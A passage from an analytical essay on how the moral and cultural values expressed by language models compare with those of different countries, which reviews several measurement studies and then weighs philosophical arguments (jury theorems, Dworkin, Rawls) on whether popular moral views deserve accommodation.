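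The remaining distance of 1.57 is still large, roughly the distance between the unprompted GPT-4o and Uruguay. Cultural prompting improved GPT-4o's match for only 71% of countries, and the best result among the five models was 81%. For some countries, it made the match much worse. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 when it was told to answer as a Finn. Its distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48, and from Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. The model may have exaggerated what it associated with each country, but the study doesn't establish this.

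*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether the language of a question gently prompts a model towards the values of that language's speakers. Many people expected this effect, since a model that learned Danish from texts Danes wrote might express Danish values when asked in Danish. The study covered English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, using Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's. For each topic, the researchers asked the model to imagine surveying ten people, had another model sort the imagined replies into for and against, and correlated the results with real surveys. Gemma models that were better at a language were also better aligned with its speakers. Among OpenAI's models, those better at a language other than English were no better aligned with its speakers, and sometimes worse.

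*LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that naming the culture in an English prompt works better than switching the language, and that doing both is no more effective than naming the culture alone. With either approach, the answers still leaned towards the same few countries. Language also cannot identify a country when several share it. Vicario and colleagues put the questions in Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco alike, so their model could not distinguish a Moroccan from a Jordanian.

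Even a well-prompted model gives a country's average answer, which may not match the user's own view. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested this with two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. For each country in the European Social Survey, the study gave the models the demographic backstories of 685 real respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. The models' answers reflected assumptions about the country rather than the views of the individual respondents. Larger models may do better, but a developer who quietly added "the user lives in Nigeria" to every conversation from Lagos would in effect be setting a default by country, with the same disadvantage for users who disagree with their neighbours.

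### How far to trust a forced choice

All this assumes that a model has views stable enough to measure, and forced-choice questions are a doubtful way to find out whether it does. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes in its review of earlier work that models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, and that irrelevant text before a question can change the answer. Rewording the question or insisting on a fixed scale also affects the answers. Rystrøm and colleagues add that models agree too readily when asked directly whether they support something, and that real users seldom ask this way.

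They also measured the instability. Repeated samples from the human survey data correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. Models asked about the same topics in varied wordings were less consistent than that in every language, and least consistent outside English. A model's self-consistency predicted its alignment better than its language skills did, so an apparent gain in alignment may just mean that a newer model's answers are less noisy.

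Newer models differ widely in how consistently and how often they answer. In the Ghent study, which put each question to the models 20 times in the same wording, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on 15%. Opus 4.7 refused or gave an unusable answer about 21% of the time, and Mistral Large less than 1%. To compare all ten models on the same questions, Wightman and colleagues had to drop eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these concerned controversial topics or specific institutions, so the scores leave out some of the questions on which people disagree most.

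The exact distances deserve little weight. A finding that a model is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands could easily reverse with another set of questions. The general direction is much more reliable. Studies with different surveys, measures, languages and models have found the closest match in north-western Europe and other rich countries, and Tao and colleagues found no systematic difference across ten wordings of the prompt. When the Ghent researchers repeated their analysis with the variation between runs included, the scores shifted considerably, but the pattern across countries and social groups remained.

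Researchers can also test models on open-ended writing tasks. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral on its issue. Five models usually ended up around the middle of Swedish politics, with no preference for a party. That doesn't show that they have no lean, because the middle of Swedish politics is liberal by world standards.

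Tao and colleagues caution that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversations. The surveys make the model choose a position, so they measure something close to endorsement. They don't show whether the model describes conservative views fairly or helps believers, so a developer who wants to know that has to test it separately.

### Do less Western models respect rights less?

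Making a model less Western might also make it agree more often with views that deny people their rights, including C. Unusually, Zhou and colleagues measured both how Western the answers were and how often the models agreed with such views. They tested five models, all now several generations old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen. BLOOM is an open model trained on text in 46 languages, and Qwen comes from China.

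They scored every country on whether it is Western (following the political scientist Samuel Huntington's classification), years of schooling, industrial strength, income per person and political rights. They then ranked countries by each score and by similarity to the model, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of countries and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. For political rights, tau was 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.30 for BLOOM, which means that the rankings agreed on about 71% and 65% of pairs, ignoring ties. For being Western, tau was 0.28 for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for BLOOM. So BLOOM and Qwen were less WEIRD than the other models, but their answers still tended to be more similar to those of WEIRD countries than to those of other countries.

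In the second half of the study, the researchers identified survey answers that violate human rights, using four documents: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration for Southeast Asia, the Arab Charter and the African Charter. They gave three language models each question, the answer and the articles of a charter, and counted the answer as a violation if at least two models labelled it a breach of the same article. To check the models' labels, two of the researchers labelled 150 randomly chosen answers by hand, and an expert settled their disagreements. The models' labels matched the final human labels 91% of the time.

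The table shows the share of each model's answers that counted as violations, with the two less WEIRD models on the right.

| Charter | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 11.9% | 13.9% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| ASEAN | 13.5% | 16.7% | 15.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Arab Charter | 10.8% | 13.0% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| African Charter | 13.1% | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% |

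According to the abstract, the less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to produce violations. The table supports this only in comparison with GPT-4, and only under two of the four charters. Under the Universal Declaration, Qwen's violation rate is 2.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4's, and BLOOM's is 3.7 points higher. Under the African Charter, the differences are 2.5 and 2.1 points. Compared with GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, Qwen's rate under the Universal Declaration is only 0.1 points higher and BLOOM's is 1.7 points higher. Llama-3 is more WEIRD than Qwen but has more violations.

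On average, the three more WEIRD models do better than the two less WEIRD ones by 1.3 points under the Universal Declaration and by about half a point under the Arab and African charters. Under the ASEAN declaration, the less WEIRD models do better by 1.4 points, and GPT-3.5 does worst of all.

GPT-4 had the fewest violations in every row. Its WEIRD scores are almost the same as GPT-3.5's, yet GPT-3.5 had 2.0 to 3.2 points more violations, depending on the charter. Something other than being Western must explain that difference, most likely how OpenAI trained GPT-4. The same factor could explain why BLOOM does worse than GPT-4.

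The method raises further doubts. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM were the judges, so three of the five models helped to mark their own answers. If about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never found any would be right 86% of the time, so the judges' 91% accuracy is not much better. The smallest figure above zero reported for any category of rights is 0.3%. If that represents a single answer, each model gave between 300 and 400 answers, and the largest gap in the headline is only 10 to 15 answers. That gap is small given that the judges were wrong on 9% of cases, mostly disputed ones about gender and discrimination.

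Some of the violations are factual claims rather than moral views. One question asks how often the authorities keep opposition candidates from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", which the judges counted as a breach of the right to take part in government, though the answer would be accurate in many countries. Other examples are more expected, such as BLOOM and Llama-3 agreeing that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. In the survey data, people in less WEIRD countries were more likely to agree with such statements, so a model matched to those populations item by item would also agree with them more often. But the study doesn't show that the less WEIRD models it tested were generally worse on rights.

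The comparison may also not work with current models, because the 2026 studies found hardly any that are less Western on these subjects. Neither Vicario and colleagues nor the Ghent team scored answers against rights charters. A good repeat of the experiment would train copies of one recent model to reflect the views of different populations, then compare their answers on a short list of questions that actually concern rights. Zhou and colleagues propose such a list.

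### Training text, raters and policy

Whether a developer should correct the lean or defend it depends partly on how it arose. One likely cause is the training text. Most of it is in English, and rich, educated people who are online wrote a disproportionate share. The most direct evidence is The Economist's exception, Talkie, whose developers trained it only on texts published before 1931. According to Il Post, it was the only one of the 25 models outside the tolerant half of the map. It was still less traditional than Latin American or African countries are today. One model can't prove much, but Talkie suggests that changing the training text can move a model a long way.

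Raters are a second possible cause. After the first stage of training, developers usually have raters compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. Rystrøm and colleagues note that companies typically hire Americans for this. When OpenAI introduced the method with GPT-3.5, the model's answers moved sharply towards secular values. Tao and colleagues suspect the raters caused this shift, but they say OpenAI has disclosed too little about its later models for them to say more.

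*Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*, a Profile.ru article about a Russian study of AI's "cultural code", quotes a researcher who claims nearly the opposite. He says Western companies outsource the work to countries such as India, so "American" models end up with Indian values. This is hard to reconcile with the results on A. Most Indians in Pew's survey condemned homosexuality, and the models answer more like Swedes. If Indian raters do much of this work, they are probably following the company's instructions on sexual ethics rather than their own opinions.

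Those instructions are a matter of policy. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the sixth model in the Swedish study and differed strongly from the rest on migration, crime and gender. A researcher quoted by Chalmers University of Technology linked this to Musk's statement that he wants the model closer to his own position. The high refusal rates of some Claude models probably also reflect a company decision. Chinese developers are officially required to support socialist values, as Profile.ru mentions, and their models avoid certain political subjects. These models still give progressive answers on same-sex marriage, which suggests that policy has shaped their answers on topics the authorities care about, and that their other answers reflect the training text that developers everywhere use.

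Of the three causes, only policy is plainly intentional. A model can come to share the sexual ethics of people who write a lot online without anyone at these companies deciding that it should. But a developer that has measured such a skew and releases the model anyway has made a choice about it, whether or not the gap wrongs anyone. Correcting the skew also involves a choice, since the developer has to decide whose average to move the model towards.

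## What the number of believers can justify

Models answer questions about sex and family more like Swedes than like Nigerians, but this gap alone does not show that anyone has been wronged. Most respondents in Tajikistan did not share GPT-3.5's answer that a man may never beat his wife, but it would be odd to conclude that OpenAI owed them a model that agreed with them. A believer in Lagos who complains about the gap on A must therefore also explain why it matters how many people share his view.

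Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two ways to treat a disagreement. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, each opinion is evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact to find, and the best they can do is compromise. Moral disagreements are harder because it isn't obvious which way to treat them. Someone who holds a common moral view can argue either that so many people are unlikely to be wrong, or that so many people deserve some accommodation even if they are.

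### Evidence of truth

The classic argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, call results of this kind the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy, which defend it as a way of reaching correct decisions. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number n of people vote on it. Each person has the same probability p of voting correctly, and they vote independently. The probability that the majority is right is then

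P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of people who vote correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. If three people are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, so the majority is right about 90% of the time.

The effect grows with the size of the group. A majority of 101 people who are each right 55% of the time is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each person is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and adding people lowers that figure further.

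Applied to A, the theorem gives impossible results. If adults in Nigeria and Sweden were independent judges who are right more often than not, both majorities would be practically certain to be right, but they contradict each other. The size of the majorities also suggests that these assumptions are wrong, since independent people with a 55% chance of finding the right answer would split about 55 to 45 in both countries. If the right answer instead differs between the two countries, Nigerian opinion is evidence only about Nigeria and gives no reason to change a global default.

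Independence is the weakest assumption. Most Nigerians learned about sex and marriage from parents, pastors, imams and teachers who drew on a few traditions, and most Swedes share schools and media with one another. Statisticians allow for such overlap by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be as informative as the correlated ones:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

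The correlation r measures how much two people's answers tend to agree for reasons other than the truth. At r = 0.1, 101 people count as about nine independent people, and a majority of nine is right about 62% of the time, compared with 84% for a majority of 101 independent people. A billion people and two billion people both count as about ten. So it hardly matters for this argument which of the earlier estimates of A's following is correct.

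When China is included, about six in ten adults in the countries surveyed hold A. A rough calculation can treat the adults on both sides as ten judges who split six to four and are each right 55% of the time. The odds in favour of A are then (0.55/0.45)², or about 1.5 to 1, which would raise an undecided person's confidence in A from 50% to about 60%. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, the same split would lower her confidence from 50% to about 40%.

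Ten judges may be an overestimate. A correlation of 0.1 would arise if everyone followed the same teaching about a third of the time and otherwise thought for themselves, with the teaching and the individuals each right 55% of the time. Whenever the teaching was wrong, fewer than four in ten people would answer correctly. Their majority would therefore be right exactly as often as the teaching, however many of them there were. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives a general limit for groups with an opinion leader. If Δp is the margin by which voters left to themselves favour the right option, a large group is sure to choose correctly only if the leader sways each voter with a probability below Δp/(Δp + 1). If voters favour the right option by 55% to 45%, Δp is 0.1 and the limit is about 9%. Religious teaching on sex surely sways believers more than that.

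A believer can accept all this and reply that his teaching is reliable because it comes from God. That may be true, but then the teaching's reliability supports A, and the number of people who follow it adds almost nothing. A better reply is that Christians, Muslims and many non-religious Chinese people condemn homosexuality without having learned it from each other. Agreement among several separate traditions is stronger evidence than agreement within one. But these traditions still amount to only a few independent judgments, and Christianity and Islam share some of their sources.

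Applying the theorem also requires evidence that people are right more often than not. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that the theorem's conclusion is highly unlikely to hold for an arbitrary set of voters, unless competent voters get enough extra weight. In morality, there is no established set of correct answers against which to measure competence. Robinson suggests that finding the correct moral theory may be like finding the correct theory of physics, in which case a popular vote would produce a "folk morality" as inaccurate as folk physics. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that advocates of rule by experts could apply the same theorem to a vote restricted to moral experts.

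### Common consent and moral disagreement

Philosophers of religion have a version of this argument that does not depend on Condorcet. The common-consent argument treats the fact that most people have believed in God as evidence that God exists. Thomas Kelly (2011) treats it as an inference to the best explanation, on which the truth of a very widespread belief may be part of the reason so many people hold it. The inference is weaker when other explanations are plausible, and agreement counts for much less when people have copied each other. Condemnation of homosexuality has other obvious explanations, such as the value placed on having children in societies where people depended on them in old age. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine the more general explanation that people hold some values because those values helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

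Linda Zagzebski argues that we all have to trust our own faculties without being able to prove them sound. Other people have similar faculties, so consistency requires trusting them too, until we have a reason not to. Another person's belief is therefore a weak reason to believe the same thing, and more believers make that reason stronger. The argument gives Swedes and Nigerians the same reason to take each other's opinion on A seriously, so it doesn't help either group decide whom to believe.

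Work on disagreement between peers makes a similar point. David Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic calculate their shares, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident, because neither has a reason to think the mistake is the other's. Adam Elga agrees about such cases but thinks moral disputes often differ. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither regards the other as equally likely to be right. Sarah McGrath is more sceptical. She argues that a person's moral belief is not knowledge if she has no more reason to suspect error in her opponent than in herself, and that morality offers few independent checks that could show who is the better judge.

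For A, this supports withholding a verdict, the second of the five levels. A secular developer can't rely on Elga's escape, because discounting believers' opinion on the grounds that they also disagree with him about God, divorce and women uses one disputed view to dismiss another. Endorsement isn't justified either, because the same evidence lowers confidence in both "it is not wrong" and "it is wrong".

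If all disagreement counted equally, the argument would also support withholding a verdict on C, which a quarter of humanity accepts in some form. To give a verdict against C, a developer needs a reason to distrust those people's answers other than disagreeing with them. One possible reason is that husbands benefit from the view. Wives don't, but in many countries they are as likely as husbands to accept it, and Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, notes that people can adapt their preferences to oppressive conditions. A woman who has no way to leave may find it easier to think that a beating is sometimes deserved. This explanation is plausible, but we couldn't have learned it by counting how many people accept C.

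### A say over a shared power

Believers can claim a say in how a model behaves even if their numbers prove nothing about morality. As Steingrüber and Baum reconstruct the argument, a developer that cannot prove its rules correct needs a political justification for them, and giving everyone affected a say might provide one.

The argument is strongest where a model has real power over its users. Steingrüber and Baum think that power is usually coercive, meaning that it limits what people can do. Their example, which is close to D, is an assistant that refuses to order meat because its makers object to eating it. Whether this coerces the user depends on how easily she can get meat elsewhere. If she can switch to another assistant or walk to a shop, the refusal restricts her no more than a vegan supermarket does. If everyone has to shop through that one assistant, the refusal coerces her.

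A believer who dislikes one model's default on A can switch to another, but nearly all the leading models lean the same way, so she will probably find a similar default there. She can still write her own sermon or ask her pastor, so the coercion is mild for now. It will grow if schools, employers and public offices come to depend on a few similar models.

Even if this is enough to give people a claim to a say, it doesn't follow that developers should copy survey results. Pew didn't ask its respondents what a model should tell someone who asks whether homosexuality is wrong. Voters also usually know that their answers will have consequences and have had the chance to hear the other side, which may not be true of survey respondents. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* makes a related criticism, arguing that existing projects that describe themselves as collective can fall short of democratic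 legitimacy even when they go beyond the developer's own values.

A model's users in Lagos and Stockholm share a product, but they are not one people in the way a country's citizens are. Citizens share courts, taxes and a parliament, and a losing minority can campaign to win the next election. It is also unclear whether a vote among users should give one ballot to each user, each adult or each state. In a vote by adults, Indians would outnumber Swedes by more than a hundred to one. Gabriel lists the question of who should be represented among the unsolved problems of voting on principles for AI.

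Even a well-run vote may produce no winner. Imagine three groups of equal size voting on the default answer to the Lagos question:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional believers | Condemn | Withhold a verdict | Affirm |
| People who dislike preaching | Withhold a verdict | Affirm | Condemn |
| Liberals who dislike evasion | Affirm | Condemn | Withhold a verdict |

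Two groups out of three prefer condemning to withholding judgment, two prefer withholding judgment to affirming, and two prefer affirming to condemning. Whichever default the developer picks, a majority would prefer another. Condorcet discovered such cycles, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that every method of turning individual rankings into a collective one violates at least one condition that seems mild.

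The deepest difficulty is that majority rule assumes each person's judgement counts the same. Someone who appeals to a majority has therefore already granted women an equal vote, and cannot then use the result to deny them equal standing. This rules out C, and also B when it means that a husband may overrule his wife's decisions, but not B as a promise she makes and keeps for her own reasons. Steingrüber and Baum point out that democrats face the same difficulty as Gabriel's approach, since it is circular to use a procedure that assumes equality to justify equality to people who reject it.

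The democratic argument extends to assistance, the third level, because a fair process with real participants could decide how far a model helps people live by their views. It does not extend to endorsement, because a vote can decide what an institution will do but cannot make a moral claim true. A legislature might still require a state school's model to teach an official morality, as some states require of their teachers, but a company with customers in a hundred countries has no such mandate.

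### Preferences about other people's lives

Ronald Dworkin gave a reason for caution about majorities that applies especially to sexual ethics. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities people want for themselves, from external preferences, which concern what others should get. He argued that a count that includes external preferences does not treat people as equals.

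Suppose a developer asks 100 users whether its model should help plan same-sex weddings. Ten want this help for themselves. Of the other 90, who will never need it, 60 want the model to refuse and 30 don't mind. If the developer counts every preference, refusing wins 60 to 10. If it counts only what people want for themselves, helping wins 10 to 0. The 60 already have a full say over their own weddings, and counting every preference also gives them a say over other people's.

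John Harsanyi defended a narrower exclusion within utilitarianism, the theory that everyone's preferences should count equally towards the total good. In a 1977 essay, he proposed leaving out antisocial preferences, such as those that arise from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarian concern for others rests on goodwill, so it cannot require anyone to help satisfy ill will. A person with malicious wishes still belongs to the moral community, but those wishes are left out of the total good.

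The two filters treat A differently. Both exclude the preference of a man who wants the model to refuse because he enjoys humiliating gay people. If a grandmother wants it to refuse because she fears for her grandson's soul, Dworkin's filter would exclude her preference because it is external, while Harsanyi's would count it because it is not malicious. Surveys on A do not record motives, so a developer applying Harsanyi's filter would have to guess how many respondents are motivated by malice.

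A society can count every preference and then use rights to block bad results, or it can filter preferences before counting them. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), Robert Goodin defended filtering first, partly because people often filter their own preferences. Someone who has to argue for a policy in public tends to drop the reasons he would be ashamed to give. But which reasons are shameful depends on local norms. In a town meeting in northern Nigeria, tolerant people would have more reason to keep quiet than intolerant ones, so publicity could filter out the wrong preferences.

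Critics of Dworkin's filter object that it removes too much. A heterosexual Swede who wants gay people to be treated equally is also expressing a preference about others' lives, as are people who hold D, whose concern is mostly for animals. Dworkin can answer that gay people have a right to equal concern whatever the count, so they should not need allies to outvote their opponents. That answer works less well for D, since animals don't vote and most legal systems give them few rights. If only people's wishes about their own lives count, an objection to slaughter made on a calf's behalf is not counted, and the objector must rely on argument. Neuman's remark that popularity would not show a discriminatory policy to be just also applies to popular ways of treating animals.

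### The burden of being corrected

Believers can also complain as individuals. Suppose a Pentecostal teacher in Lagos asks for a lesson plan on marriage, and the plan ends with a paragraph about the equal worth of other kinds of family. A humanist in Stockholm asks for a naming ceremony speech and gets only the speech. The teacher has to delete the paragraph, and something like this happens to her every week. Correcting one person this way is trivial, but a single system may do it millions of times, always to people on the same side.

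Gabriel (2025) offers a framework for such complaints in *A Matter of Principle?*, an argument he developed with Geoff Keeling. He rejects both the idea that AI should simply follow people's intentions and the popular formula that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties, and he thinks the usual justification for both is of the wrong kind. In his view, AI should follow principles that result from fair processes and that its developers can justify publicly. A default that burdens only believers would need a justification that could be given to them too.

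The teacher objects that the model treats her request differently from a comparable one. She can object to this without claiming a right to agreement, which nobody has. A library does not wrong a reader by stocking books that contradict him, and a doctor does not wrong a patient by correcting a mistake. The developer can test for unequal treatment by sending matched requests from users with different convictions and counting unrequested corrections. The teacher has a case if the model adds comments to her lesson plan but not to the humanist's speech. She has none if it comments on both or neither, regardless of how it answers questions about marriage.

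The number of people who share a complaint can affect how soon a developer should deal with it, but not whether it is valid. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, holds that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The strength of the teacher's claim depends on how badly the correction affects her and whether there was a good reason for it. Neither depends on how many people are in her position. A vegan who asks for a dinner menu and gets an unrequested lecture on protein has the same sort of complaint, even though few people share his view. But if a developer can fix only one fault this month, it has a reason to begin with the one that affects a hundred million people.

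Contractualists, who judge rules by whether each person affected could reasonably reject them, go further. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), contractualist proposals for AI seek norms that diverse stakeholders would endorse rather than relying on aggregated preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise describes standards that developers can justify to each stakeholder, on grounds that none can reasonably reject. Contractualists usually compare complaints one person at a time, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a large one. If a model turns away prospective tenants because they are a male couple, they can complain that they lost a home. If the model refuses to screen them out, the landlord can complain that he must sort the applications himself, but the same complaint from a million landlords would not outweigh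 the couple's.

Local prevalence can even weaken a majority's claim to accommodation. A believer in Lagos who disagrees with a model's answer can turn to neighbours, clergy and newspapers that share his view, while a gay man there may have nobody else to ask if the answer condemns him. The size of the local majority therefore makes such an answer more harmful to him.

As an argument about fair treatment, the number of people who hold a moral view supports helping them without moralizing and giving verdicts only when asked. It doesn't entitle a user who asks for a verdict to hear the one he prefers.

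### Trust and social peace

A company may want to accommodate popular views simply because people who feel despised when they use a model may stop using it, move to a rival or press their government to ban it. Robinson treats public acceptance as a pragmatic reason to compromise, and quotes Awad and colleagues on self-driving cars. They argued in 2018 that even if ethicists agreed on how a car should behave in an unavoidable crash, their work would be useless if the public rejected the answer and kept driving ordinary cars. Similarly, a farmer in northern Nigeria who gives up a model because it lectures him about marriage also loses its medical advice when his daughter has a fever.

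That example includes a moral reason, the daughter's health, as well as a commercial one. Social peace is another moral reason. Robinson reports the legal theorist Larry Alexander's view that communities need authoritative ways to settle moral disagreements, because these help people cooperate, reduce errors and make decisions easier. Popular opinion could also restrain a model with eccentric values. In Robinson's example, a system devoted to maximising total happiness might try to fill the planet with as many people as it could hold. That plan would be unpopular, which would count against it in a system that had to combine the moral views of everyone affected. But different ways of combining views give different results, some of which could also be disastrous.

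Prudence has two defects as a guide to defaults. First, it responds more to a group's power and anger than to its size. A prudent company would do more for ten million people who would boycott a model over one sentence than for a hundred million who wouldn't much care. It would do almost nothing for gay Nigerians, who are few and often in hiding, or for animals. Second, prudence gives no stable answer for a single global model, because a default that placates people in Lagos may cause a boycott in Stockholm. Robinson observes that no method of compromise can guarantee that everyone accepts the outcome.

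Prudence also sets no limit among the five levels. If a large enough market demanded software that rejected gay tenants, a purely prudent company would supply it. The tenants could accept "your complaint is weaker than the landlord's" as at least the right kind of justification, but not "the landlord is a bigger customer." Prudence can therefore only help a company choose among defaults that are acceptable on other grounds.

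### What a user probably means

When a request is ambiguous, a model can use the prevalence of moral views in the user's area to guess what the user wants. This use of prevalence needs no moral theory to justify it. If a woman in Jakarta asks for a talk on "a good marriage" for her mosque, she probably wants one that fits ordinary Muslim teaching, and a model that wrote about open relationships would have misunderstood her request.

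A model makes the same inference when it takes "football" to mean different games in Lagos and Chicago. The inference works equally well for true views, false views and matters of taste, so it gives the model no moral reason to accommodate any of them. It supports helping users with the request they actually made. It is of little use when someone asks directly whether same-sex relations are wrong, because the meaning of the question is already clear.

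Whether a guess is good also depends on how much harm it would do if it were wrong. Suppose a mother in Lagos writes that her son has told her he is gay, and asks what she should say to him. If 96% of Nigerian adults hold A, a model that assumes she does too will usually be right. When it is wrong, it may tell a supportive mother how to condemn her child. Her message is usually better evidence of her views than the country she lives in, and the model can ask in one sentence what she hopes will come of the conversation.

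### Why rarity proves little

If having many believers is only weak evidence for a view, then having few is only weak evidence against it. At most 4% of Americans told Pew that eating meat is wrong. Most of the rest grew up eating meat, and many may never have considered the case for D at length, so their answers are correlated for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Some vegetarians also learned their view at home, as many Jains and Hindus do. An American who came to D as an adult, against her family's habits, reached her view more independently of her neighbours, though that alone doesn't make her right.

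Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted many serious injustices, and concludes that it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality. People who wanted to abolish slavery were once a small minority in the societies that practised it. But the rarity of a view is not evidence of insight, since flat-earthers are a small minority too.

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose a rule for moral uncertainty that shows how a rare view can matter in practice. They recommend choosing the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of how good or bad the act is on each moral view, weighted by the probability that the view is correct. Suppose a meat-eater thinks there is a 10% chance that a view on which a year of eating meat has a badness of 100 units is true. If she gives up meat for the year, she loses 5 units of pleasure and convenience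 on any view. Eating meat has an expected badness of 10 and abstaining has one of 5, so under this rule she should abstain even though she believes the view is probably false.

The rule is open to abuse because anyone can make their view prevail by claiming higher stakes for it. A believer who thinks that homosexual acts deprive a soul of eternal life can assign a million units to A, and then even a tiny probability that A is true outweighs every ordinary interest of gay people. Whoever uses the rule has to decide which views are probable enough to count. Survey shares can't settle that, because they would give A far more weight than D before anyone had looked at an argument for either.

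In practice, this affects how a developer handles the first level, fair description. A user who asks what people think about eating meat should learn that very few Americans call it wrong, and why those few do. If the model left out D because few people hold it, the user would miss the position she is least likely to have heard from people she knows.

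## Testing whether a view is reasonable

If the number of people who hold a view is a poor guide to whether an AI should accommodate it, the developer has to examine the view itself. The best-known test of whether a view is reasonable comes from John Rawls, an American philosopher who asked how a democracy could treat its citizens fairly when their religions and philosophies would never agree. His problem is similar to the developer's, but not identical.

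### Fair terms and honest disagreement

Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, gives reasonable people two marks. They are ready to offer others fair terms of cooperation as equals, and they keep to those terms when others do, even if they could gain by breaking them. They also accept the burdens of judgement, his name for the ordinary causes of disagreement among people who reason in good faith. He lists six:

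- The evidence on a hard question is complex and points in different directions.
- People who agree on which considerations matter may still weigh them differently.
- Our concepts are vague and have borderline cases, so we have to interpret them.
- A person's whole experience of life shapes how she reads evidence and ranks values.
- Often there are moral considerations of different kinds on both sides, with no obvious way to compare them.
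- No society has room for every value, so people must choose between things worth having.

A person can accept these burdens without doubting her own view. She can be certain that scripture is the word of God and still see how her neighbour, who grew up elsewhere, could think honestly about it and disagree. But she gives up using political power to suppress the neighbour's view.

Rawls (1997) sets out a criterion of reciprocity in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, an essay on how citizens should justify laws to each other. Whoever proposes terms must think it reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, not because they are weak or have been manipulated. His example is Michael Servetus, who died at the stake for heresy in Calvin's Geneva. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but nobody could expect him to accept the reason.

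Rawls also distinguishes accepting fair terms from keeping a truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other only while neither could win. Similarly, a Pentecostal in Stockholm who leaves her gay neighbours alone may accept them as equals, or she may lack the votes to restrict them. The laws she would support in Lagos, where most people agree with her, would be better evidence of whether she accepts them as equals.

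### From citizens to a company's product

Rawls wrote about citizens who usually enter their society at birth and leave it at death. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes his description of them in *Political Liberalism* as people who "exercise final political and coercive power over one another". His restrictions on argument therefore apply to judges, officials and candidates for office. He explicitly exempts media of any kind and what he calls the background culture, which includes churches and universities.

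A chatbot company belongs to the background culture too. Rawls's theory allows a church to release a model that condemns same-sex relations, or a humanist society to release one that makes fun of churches. A developer who holds a general-purpose model to Rawls's standard is applying it by analogy. The analogy is good when a ministry uses the model to decide benefit claims, because the claimants can't go elsewhere, but poor when an app uses it to help people write novels.

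Another difference is that Rawls classified people and comprehensive doctrines, which are whole systems of belief such as Catholicism or utilitarianism, while a developer has to classify single opinions. Nussbaum's *Una revisión de “Liberalismo político” de Rawls* (2014, the Spanish translation of a 2011 article) cites a footnote in which Rawls says that a doctrine is not unreasonable as such merely because it leads to an unreasonable conclusion in one or several cases. A single opinion also doesn't show a model whether the person who wrote it is reasonable. Two men may both write "I believe homosexuality is a sin", though one campaigns to repeal the law against same-sex relations and the other reports his neighbours to the police.

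A view passes the nearest usable version of the test if someone who offers others equal terms and accepts the burdens of judgement could hold it and act on it without breaking those terms. Rawls applies the same account of toleration to reasonable and unreasonable doctrines, and it depends on people's conduct. So even if a view fails the test, a developer cannot cite him as a reason to hide it from users who ask about it.

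### Believers who can't argue like philosophers

Rawls's definition of a reasonable doctrine includes theoretical conditions as well as the ethical condition of fairness. Al-Gharbi (2016), in *Epistemological Pluralism, Cognitive Liberalism & Authentic Choice*, lists the theoretical conditions: the doctrine should be more or less consistent, rank its values, stay fairly stable within some intellectual tradition, and respond to evidence and reasons. Martha Nussbaum objects that these have nothing to do with how people treat each other. She argues that a follower of astrology or a New Age religion may have beliefs that barely fit together and still fully respect her fellow citizens as equals. Nussbaum would keep only the ethical condition.

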